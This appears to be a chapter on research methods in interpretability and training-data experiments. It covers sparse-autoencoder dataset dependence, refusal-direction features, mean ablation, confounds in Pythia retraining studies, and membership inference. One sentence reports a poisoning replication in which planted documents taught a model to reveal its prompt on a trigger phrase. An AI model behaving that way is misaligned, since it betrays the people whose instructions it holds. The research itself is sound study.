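In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested how much the training text affects a dictionary. They trained two dictionaries on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot, with the same settings. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens of text. One used the "uncopyrighted" Pile and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with various chatbots. They wrapped both kinds of text in the model's usual chat formatting.

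They first checked how well each dictionary reconstructed the model's activations on both kinds of text.

| Dictionary's training text | Text used for the check | Variance explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 57 |
| Pile | Chat | 75.4% | 75 |
| Chat | Pile | 74.2% | 71 |
| Pile | Pile | 80.8% | 63 |

Each dictionary did better on the kind of text it was trained on, and by similar amounts. On these measures, the Pile dictionary looks only slightly worse at describing a chatbot's activations.

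A more specific test showed a much larger gap. In many chatbots, a single direction in the activations strongly affects whether the model refuses a request. Kissane and colleagues estimated this refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation at the end of 64 harmless instructions from its average at the end of 64 harmful ones. They then tried to rebuild it from a few features at a time. They needed more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to do better than one feature from the chat dictionary.

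The three most important features from the chat dictionary had clear roles. Two were active at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless ones. Of the three from the Pile dictionary, one was active mainly on new lines, often in text about chemistry. Kissane and colleagues also gave the model 100 harmful instructions while removing a single feature from its activations. Removing the best chat feature stopped more refusals than removing the best Pile feature, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

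Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions. The closest Pile feature is consistent with this, since it often responded to words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared. The formatting may also contribute, because they presented each Pile text as if it were a user's instruction, so the dictionary learned what the end of an instruction looks like mostly from articles and program code. A third dictionary, trained on only 100 million tokens of users' instructions without the chatbots' replies, still did better than the Pile dictionary on many of the tests.

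The experiment covers one small model, with one dictionary for each kind of text, which is a weakness because dictionaries also vary by chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. If a researcher trains one dictionary on the Pile and another on chat text and finds that most features differ, much of that difference could therefore be chance. The gap between one feature and more than 32 is harder to attribute to chance, but repeating the experiment with several seeds would settle the question.

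### Later work on the choice of text

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries across random seeds as well as datasets. They counted a feature as shared if its best one-to-one match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). For Pythia-2.8B, 29% of features were shared when the dictionaries were trained on text the model had generated, and 13% when they were trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. For Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 71% and 61%, but two other instruction datasets did as well as the model's own text.

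In five other models, results for dictionaries trained on the Pile and on FineWeb differed by at most 3.4 percentage points. Each percentage compares two dictionaries trained on the same text, so the two corpora could produce equally stable dictionaries that contain different features.

A dictionary's individual features can also depend heavily on the amount of training text, even when the dictionary reconstructs activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on fewer tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. In one set of experiments on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference's after 5 million tokens, but only 2% of features closely matched the reference. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

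Ghosh and colleagues also varied how they selected activations from the same stream of text. Random selection gave better reconstruction, but choosing activations that were as different as possible gave features that a language model could describe more accurately in 79% of comparisons. The sampling method therefore affects how good a dictionary looks, even when the corpus and the number of tokens are the same.

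A much larger dictionary might include the rare patterns that a small one leaves out. The dictionary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million features, 64 times as many as those of Kissane and colleagues. The researchers trained it on 136 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training documents, then used it to study a chatbot's conversations. They did not train a matching dictionary on chat text, so the study does not show how much the extra size makes up for training on ordinary documents.

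A feature that works on one dataset may also fail on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that they performed inconsistently on new kinds of questions.

### Replacing an activation with its average

High activation doesn't show that the model uses a feature. Researchers test whether it does by ablation, in which they replace a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input and measure how much worse the model does.

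Replacing a component's activation with zero can disrupt later parts of the model, because the normal activation may be far from zero and those parts may rely on it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that using zero gave noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference distribution. This removes information that varies within the reference text and keeps what is constant.

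Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small identifies who receives something. If a sentence starts with Mary and John going to a shop and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". To do this, it has to detect that John appears twice. Every test sentence repeats a name, so averaging activations over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. The researchers therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar. An average over the Pile would have removed the grammar as well, and the measured effect would have combined the loss of grammar with the loss of information about the repeated name.

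A simple example shows how the domain shares of the reference text affect the result. Suppose a feature has an activation of 6 on every code token and 0 on every prose token. If code makes up a share c of the sample, the feature's mean activation is

6 × c + 0 × (1 − c) = 6c

The table shows the effect of replacing the feature's activation with this mean. The last column gives the average absolute change on a test text that is 10% code.

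| Code in the reference sample | Mean activation | Change on code tokens | Change on prose tokens | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.6 | −5.4 | +0.6 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 3 | −3 | +3 | 3 |

If the sample contains no code, ablation switches the feature off in code and has no effect on prose. With a sample that is half code, ablation only halves the feature's activation in code and makes the feature strongly active in prose. If each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the model's score for a semicolon, the odds of a semicolon in prose rise by a factor of about 4.5. The feature then seems important for predicting prose, although it is normally inactive there.

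Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of damage spoofing, because the new value gives the rest of the model false information. They distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information the component normally carries. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant value that does the least damage. On the task with Mary and John, this value typically caused 33% as much damage as the mean and 11% as much as zero. About two thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under mean ablation therefore came from the replacement value. The best constant also depends on the text, since they choose it to minimise damage on a particular set of inputs.

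Researchers can check how much their conclusions depend on the replacement value by repeating an experiment with a different one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, used zero in its main experiments and then repeated them with averages over altered versions of the test prompts. Researchers studying a feature that responds to code could similarly try reference samples with different shares of code.

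### A new description or a new model

Changing the sample in these methods changes the description of a fixed model. Researchers who compare results carelessly can confuse this with the effect of changing the training text, which changes the model itself.

Suppose a researcher trains a second model on the Pile without GitHub and finds that a component's mean activation is 0, down from 0.6 in the first model. If the researcher measured the first model on the full Pile and the second on text without code, the change in sample may explain the entire drop, since the first model could also have averaged 0 on text without code. Both models need to be measured on the same sample, and it has to include code. Training a separate dictionary for each model would introduce another difference between the measurements, because some features change with the dictionary's random seed.

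Kissane and colleagues trained two more dictionaries on the base version of Qwen, from before its chat training, using the same two datasets. The dictionary trained with the base model and chat text reconstructed the chatbot's refusal direction better than the one trained with the chatbot and the Pile. For this task, the choice of text mattered more than the version of the model.

This result is about how well a dictionary can describe refusals, not what causes them. Removing every harmful request from the dictionary's training text might eliminate its refusal features, but the chatbot would still refuse the same requests.

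## What can go wrong in these comparisons

Even when researchers measure both models in a retraining experiment on the same sample, they can attribute an effect to the wrong feature of the data or mistake chance variation for an effect. Most of these problems can be fixed, often with one more control run.

### Removing text adds other text

Domain shares add up to 100%, so lowering one raises another. If a researcher drops GitHub from the Pile and rescales the rest, Pile-CC's share rises from 18.11% to 18.11 ÷ 0.9241 = 19.60%, and PubMed Central's from 14.40% to 15.58%. If the researcher instead replaces GitHub only with more Pile-CC web pages, Pile-CC's share rises to 25.70%. Both methods remove all the GitHub code but produce different training corpora, so their results could differ.

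Suppose a test score changes by bᵢ for each percentage point of domain i. Then

change in score = Σ bᵢ × (change in the share of domain i)

Removing GitHub code from the Pile can lower or raise a model's score, depending on what replaces it. Suppose each percentage point of the training data adds 0.3 to the score if it is code, 0.1 if it is web pages and 0.4 if it is research papers. Replacing the 7.59 points of GitHub code with web pages then changes the score by 7.59 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −1.5, while replacing them with research papers changes it by 7.59 × (0.4 − 0.3) = +0.8.

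The changes in the domains' shares always add up to zero, so adding the same number to every domain's coefficient b would not change the results. Experiments that keep the amount of text fixed can therefore measure only differences between domains. They can estimate the effect of replacing web pages with code, but the effect of code alone has no definite value. A researcher can also remove text without replacing it, but then the model trains for fewer steps. The best remedy is to try two quite different replacements and check whether the result holds for both.

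Even a small edit can shift the overall mix of words. Nadkarni and colleagues report how far each of their edits moved the frequencies of all tokens, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no tokens in common). Replacing the documents that mentioned both terms of a fact moved them by 0.003 to 0.017, and replacing the documents that mentioned either term moved them by 0.047 to 0.096. The edit that made pronouns feminine in the smaller model changed only 0.6% of tokens, yet it scored 0.021, more than an edit that replaced 8.5% of them. Pronouns are very common, and every change went in the same direction. (The scale seems to be the square root of the measure they name, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, since changing 0.6% of tokens can't produce a divergence of 0.021. The ranking of the edits is the same either way.)

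### How much two runs differ by chance

Nadkarni and colleagues got different results from identical reruns, so they repeated every run. Suppose a researcher does five runs on the original text and five on the edited text, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(2²/5 + 2²/5) = 1.26

With five runs per group, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.9 points on either side of the measured difference, so a difference of 2 points would be compatible with no effect. Halving the standard error takes 20 runs per group. With one run per group, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the researcher couldn't estimate the standard deviation from the runs at all.

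Pairing each edited run with a control run that has the same starting weights and data order can help, because the two scores may then rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.75, the standard error drops from 1.26 to 0.63. That correlation isn't guaranteed, because a small change early in training may be enough to make the two runs diverge.

Some published effects are too small to distinguish from chance with so few runs. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that the DPR search found for MMLU questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 86.0%. The standard deviations were 0.8 and 2.8 over three runs each, so the difference has a standard error of 1.7 points and an interval of at least 4.7 points either way. The 3.8-point fall could therefore be chance. Chance can't explain the 41.5-point fall on SciQ in the same experiments, which is about 27 standard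 errors.

Repeating runs doesn't reduce the error that comes from having few test questions. The OpenBookQA experiments had only 47 target questions for the smaller model and 50 for the larger. At 80% accuracy on 47 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of 5.8 points when the result is used to estimate accuracy on similar questions.

To measure this noise in Pythia, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared the ten runs with different seeds at each of its five smallest sizes. Average accuracy was mostly stable. Individual answers were much less so. For each size, they measured how often a run gave the same answers as the original, using Cohen's kappa:

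κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is 25%, this means the two models give the same answer about 62.5% of the time. So two models with the same accuracy, trained on the same corpus, can disagree on more than a third of the questions. A comparison of one edited model with one control will therefore show many changed answers even if the edit had no effect.

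Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. If one of these had been the only run on an edited corpus, the edit would have looked harmful. A plot of the loss during training would have revealed the spike. Statistics of the weights also set these runs apart well before their scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably, so researchers can't count on spotting a bad run early enough to save much compute.

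Results on the gender bias tests varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues think this reflects poor tests, with too few or badly written items, more than real differences in bias. The variation is a reason for caution about the CrowS-Pairs result in Pythia, which rests on one edited run per model size. We can't tell from the extra seeds how much caution is needed, because they only cover models up to 410 million parameters, and the clearest changes came in larger models. The extra runs also differ from the original run from the first step, whereas the edited models shared at least 79% of their training with the published ones and should vary less.

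To claim that a kind of text affects language models, and not just one model, a researcher needs to measure the variation between runs with new seeds. Those runs show how much models trained on the Pile vary in general, while reruns from a shared checkpoint show only how much one model could have varied over a short stretch of training.

Starting weights and data order may also affect results unequally. Nishida and colleagues examined variants of the 160-million-parameter model that changed only one of the two. Their estimates of which topics mattered at each point in training were very consistent across starting weights and somewhat less consistent across data orders. Three runs of each kind provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that a data experiment should use more than one ordering of the text.

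### Choosing questions by their results

Many experiments test the model only on items it has just learned, because an edit to the data is most likely to affect those. This makes the results prone to regression to the mean. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 200 questions right. It gets about 100 right in one run, and a researcher selects those. In a rerun with the same data, it will get about 50 of them right, so accuracy on the selected questions halves without any edit.

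The experiments with multiple-choice questions show how large this effect can be. Nadkarni and colleagues selected questions that the original model had just learned, so its accuracy on them was 100% by definition. When they retrained on the same text, accuracy was between 78% and 90%. In the opposite experiment, they selected questions that the original model did not yet answer correctly, so its accuracy was 0%, and a model retrained on the same text got 12% to 21% of them right.

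The researchers had required the model to stay correct at later checkpoints to exclude lucky guesses, but this evidently didn't exclude all the questions that could go either way. Their fresh control runs solved the problem. On OpenBookQA, the larger model scored 65.3% after they replaced the BM25 documents, which is 34.7 points below the original model's 100% but only 12.7 points below the control runs' 78.0%. Without the control runs, nearly two thirds of the apparent effect would have come from the selection of questions.

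Researchers who choose a corpus by its score also tend to overestimate its quality. If ten mixtures are equally good and single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring mixture will on average score about 3 points above its true value. Training a new model on that mixture with a new seed gives an estimate free of this bias.

A fresh control run doesn't make the selected items typical. An edit that prevents a model from learning a borderline question may have no effect on something the model already knows well, so the measured effect size applies only to items chosen in a similar way.

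### Documents that a search catches or misses

Editing certain documents in a dataset requires a search to find them. If the search misses some, the effect of the edit usually looks too small, because the model can still learn from the missed documents. Editing irrelevant documents that the search catches adds an unplanned change to the experiment.

One MMLU question asks what increases when someone squeezes an air-filled party balloon (its density). The BM25 search's best matches included a page about a home-made musical instrument whose player can squeeze a balloon harder to change the volume, and replacing this page removes no information about density.

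The relevance ratings probably overstate how accurate the search was. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 rate only the 20 highest-scoring documents for each question but replaced the top 1,000. Relevance presumably declines further down the list, so the share of replaced documents that contained an answer was probably lower than the 10% to 61% they found for the top 20.

Deleting a random set of documents of the same size is a useful control, but it doesn't account for the words that irrelevant matches share with the question. Losing those words might affect the answer. A better control would replace only the matches that a rater judged irrelevant. If accuracy still falls, the loss of information in the relevant documents wasn't the cause. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that GPT-5 could not practically read the millions of documents in a stretch of training, but would have to read at most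 47,000 matches for 47 questions.

Exact searches also undercount. Huang and colleagues looked at sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could recite even though a search found them less than once in 5 million training examples. They sorted these by hand:

| Kind of sequence | Share |
|---|---|
| Filled-in templates, with the variable part usually in the prompt | 54% |
| Variants of other text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
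| Patterns that continue themselves, such as numbered lists | 17% |
| Combinations of common patterns | 8% |

The search results alone would wrongly suggest that the model memorises text after seeing it once. The search undercounted the variants because it didn't recognise the other copies. For much of the rest, the model could predict the continuation without having memorised it. A good way to catch both errors is to test whether a checkpoint from before the supposed first copy can already generate the text.

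### Restarting with the wrong settings

Researchers who lack the optimizer state sometimes restart training with an empty one. Adam moves each weight by roughly

learning rate × (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient)

If training restarts with an empty optimizer state, the averages of the gradient and of its square both come from the first batch alone. The fraction that sets each weight's step is then 1 or −1, so every weight moves by the full learning rate. Later, gradients from different batches partly cancel in the numerator, while their squares can't cancel in the denominator, so most steps are smaller. The first few batches after a restart therefore have an unusually strong effect on the model.

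Huang and colleagues avoided this in their experiments on repeated passages. They started from an earlier checkpoint with an empty optimizer, trained until its averages had built up, and used the resulting state. But in their test of a single copy, they used a new optimizer and put the passage in the first batch, which should have exaggerated how much the model memorised. The model still reproduced only about 12 tokens at its peak, so if anything this strengthens their conclusion that a single copy has little effect.

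An edit late in training has the opposite problem, because the learning rate is low by then. Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve, and its sum over any part of the run gives a rough measure of how much that part can move the weights. By this measure, the last 7% of steps, where Biderman and colleagues changed the pronouns, supply about 1.3% of the total, and the last 21% supply about 5%. The same edit might have had a much larger effect in the middle of the run.

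However, a model has less time to forget what it sees late in training. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested this by watermarking part of the training text with random noise, which they added to the vectors that represent the tokens. They later checked whether the model's gradients still carried a trace of that noise. They detected it more often when they had added it later in training.

The low learning rate weakens edits made late in training, but the model also has less time to forget them. An experiment that makes the edit at only one point in training can't show which effect is larger. Repeating the edit at several points would show how much the timing matters, as would training both the edited run and the control on unedited text afterwards and measuring how much of the difference remains.

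### The wrong version of the text

The standard Pythia models trained on about 90% of the Pile's tokens, so a document that appears once in the Pile has roughly a one in ten chance of not having been used in training. If a researcher takes 1,000 such documents as examples of training text, the model never trained on about 100 of them, and the measured average effect of training on them will be about a tenth too small. Researchers can avoid this error by using the tools that reconstruct each training batch.

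Each extra seed needs its own record of the training sequences. EleutherAI's training program shuffles documents before it joins them and cuts them into sequences, so a new seed produces new sequences rather than the old ones in a new order. A passage that fits in one sequence in the original run may be split across two in another. The part of the Pile that training never reaches presumably also differs between seeds, so models that missed a document could serve as controls for those that trained on it.

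The Pythia models trained with different random seeds all use the standard Pile, while many of the best-known Pythia experiments, including the pronoun edit, use models trained on the deduplicated version. Nishida and colleagues used the deduplicated models to compare sizes and the standard ones to compare seeds, so a difference between those two sets of results could come from the training text.

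### What a domain label includes

Domain labels can mislead even when the text is right. Source labels combine subject, layout and quality, and topic labels still mix some of these. Nishida and colleagues found that some texts contributed little in the first half of training, including a list of web links in HTML, labelled "Computers & Electronics", and a passage of formal logic full of LaTeX symbols, labelled "Science". The markup and symbols, rather than the subject matter, may explain why the model was slow to benefit from these texts.

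A researcher could separate topic from format by varying them independently. For example, four added texts could be code files, ordinary articles about software, recipes laid out as structured data, and articles about food. Format is the better explanation if the code and the structured recipes have similar effects, and topic is the better explanation if the code and the software articles do. The researcher should also vary quality independently, since text from one source may be better written than text from another.

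### A warning from membership inference

One example of a comparison that measured the wrong thing comes from research on membership inference, which means trying to work out whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest method uses the model's loss on the text, assuming that a model predicts text it has trained on better than text it hasn't. Several papers reported good results with methods of this kind.

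Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods for detecting whether a text was in Pythia's training data. They used the Pile's test set, a random sample of the corpus, as the text outside the training data. The standard measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outside text, so guessing gives 0.5. GitHub was the only one of the seven domains where any method's AUC exceeded 0.6.

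They then kept the same model and the same Wikipedia articles from the Pile, but compared those articles with ones created in August 2023 or later. The table shows the AUC of three methods for the 12-billion-parameter model trained on the deduplicated Pile. The middle row covers only test texts in which at most 20% of the seven-word sequences also occur in the training data.

| Outside texts | Loss | Loss minus another model's loss | Loss on the least likely tokens |
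|---|---|---|---|
| Test set of the Pile | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.517 |
| Test set, little overlap with training text | 0.666 | 0.677 | 0.644 |
| Articles from August 2023 or later | 0.680 | 0.796 | 0.719 |

The model's training was the same in every row. The newer articles cover new events and use new terms, so the model predicts them less well whether or not it memorised anything. The methods were detecting a text's date, which made them seem to detect whether the text was in the training data. Subtracting another model's loss, which should correct for how difficult a text is, did not remove the effect of the dates and gave the highest score of all.

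*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about one of these methods, which scores a text by its least likely tokens. The paper reports that when the outside texts came from the Pile's validation set, the method's AUC fell to about 0.4 on two of the Pile's domains, ArXiv and OpenWebText2, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Researchers can make the same mistake in data experiments whenever they compare text a model trained on with text it didn't. If they insert articles from 2022 and use articles from 2024 as the comparison, the model may do better on the inserted ones for reasons unrelated to the insertion. Random assignment prevents this, as in the experiments where researchers tossed a coin for each pair of documents or gave each passage a random number of copies. When random assignment is impossible, Duan and colleagues recommend comparing the outside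 texts with a sample held out from the original corpus, to see whether both overlap equally with the training data. Researchers can also score both groups of texts using a checkpoint from before the model trained on either group, since any difference in scores at that point comes from the texts themselves.

Random assignment doesn't make held-out text new to the model. Duan and colleagues found that on average 76.9% of the seven-word runs in GitHub's test documents also occur in the training data, as do 62.3% of those in FreeLaw and 41.0% of those in PubMed Central. The model has already learned much of what these documents contain from the training data, so comparing training and test documents measures only the added effect of training on the exact document.

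The methods are also poor at recognising text that is almost identical to training text. Duan and colleagues replaced as little as one randomly chosen token in passages the model had trained on. The loss-based method classified none of these altered passages as training text, even with a threshold loose enough to misclassify 10% of real texts from outside the training data. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information in a text.

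### From the Pile to other text

The results of a well-controlled experiment on the Pile may not apply to another corpus. Nearly all of the Pile is English. Biderman and colleagues considered training Pythia on several languages but doubted the quality of the available corpora and lacked equally thorough tests for other languages. The text also ends in 2020, before chatbots such as ChatGPT became popular, so it contains few of the chatbot conversations and machine-written pages that later corpora include. An effect that depends on competition from such text might be weaker or stronger in those corpora.

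Some findings have held up on newer text. Bordt and Pawelczyk used OLMo 2's corpus for five experiments, out of ten in total, that replicated earlier work, and they report that all five agreed with the original results. The replications covered contaminated questions, rare tokens, exact recall, poisoning and forgetting. In the poisoning experiment, poisoned documents taught a model to reveal its prompt when it met a trigger phrase. In the forgetting experiment, the probability the model assigned to a batch of text jumped just after training on it, then fell much of the way back.

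The results agree more in direction than in size. Accuracy on contaminated questions rose less than in the original experiment, although both models had a similar amount of training for their size. The contamination result is also not independent confirmation, since Bordt led the original experiment too.

The pronoun edit also reduced bias in both Pythia and OLMo 2, so the direction of that effect is fairly certain, but how it relates to model size is not.

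### From small models to large ones

The Pythia models have at most 12 billion parameters, and most experiments that retrain from scratch use much smaller models. Researchers usually want to know whether a result from a small model predicts what a larger one would do.

In the RegMix experiments, results from 1-million-parameter models predicted almost perfectly how whole mixtures would rank when used to train 1-billion-parameter models. But a ranking can stay the same across model sizes even when the size of an effect changes. If three corpora score 30, 31 and 32 with a small model and 40, 41 and 60 with a large one, the rankings agree exactly, but nobody could predict from the small model's scores how much the third corpus would help the large one.

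In the reward-model experiment of September 2026, weights calculated on one model worked about as well on smaller and larger models in the same family but hardly helped a model from another family.

Small models can also fail to show an effect that exists. On four of the eight standard tests that van der Wal and colleagues used, including WinoGrande and the harder ARC questions, all five model sizes did no better than guessing. No change to the data can lower a score already at chance, and a modest improvement in knowledge may not raise it. The probability a model assigns to the right answer is usually a better measure for models of this size, because it can reveal changes too small to affect which answer the model chooses.

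Development during training looks similar across model sizes, which is some reason to trust small models but doesn't show that they would respond to a change in the corpus as large ones would. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how well information about grammar, topic and other properties could be read from the models' activations at each checkpoint. The scores followed nearly the same course at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99. But the models all trained on the same corpus, and a high correlation is unsurprising because they all started from random weights and improved.

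van der Wal and colleagues could also use patterns learned from models with 31 to 160 million parameters to explain which of the 410-million-parameter runs did badly. That result rests on ten runs, and most of the variation came from the two that failed.

Nishida and colleagues compared models across a wider range of sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The text that contributed most changed during training at every size, but the change came later in the smaller models and was weaker in the larger ones. An experiment at step 40,000 may therefore compare a small and a large model at different stages of development. Comparing them at several checkpoints would help distinguish a difference in timing from a difference in the effect itself.

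### After instruction tuning

Most of these experiments test base models, which have learned only to predict text. Developers train chatbots further on instructions and with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that score well. This later training can remove the effect of a data intervention. For example, fine-tuning brought the GPT-2 models trained on disrupted parallel structures about level with their controls.

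Some effects of changing the training data last longer than others when the model is trained further. For example, models trained on text filtered to remove hazardous biology tend to stay ignorant of it for longer. A model can learn a missing fact only from text that states it, but a few examples may be enough to restore a skill it can still partly perform. Researchers can find out which kind of effect they have by giving the edited model and the control the same further training and testing both again.
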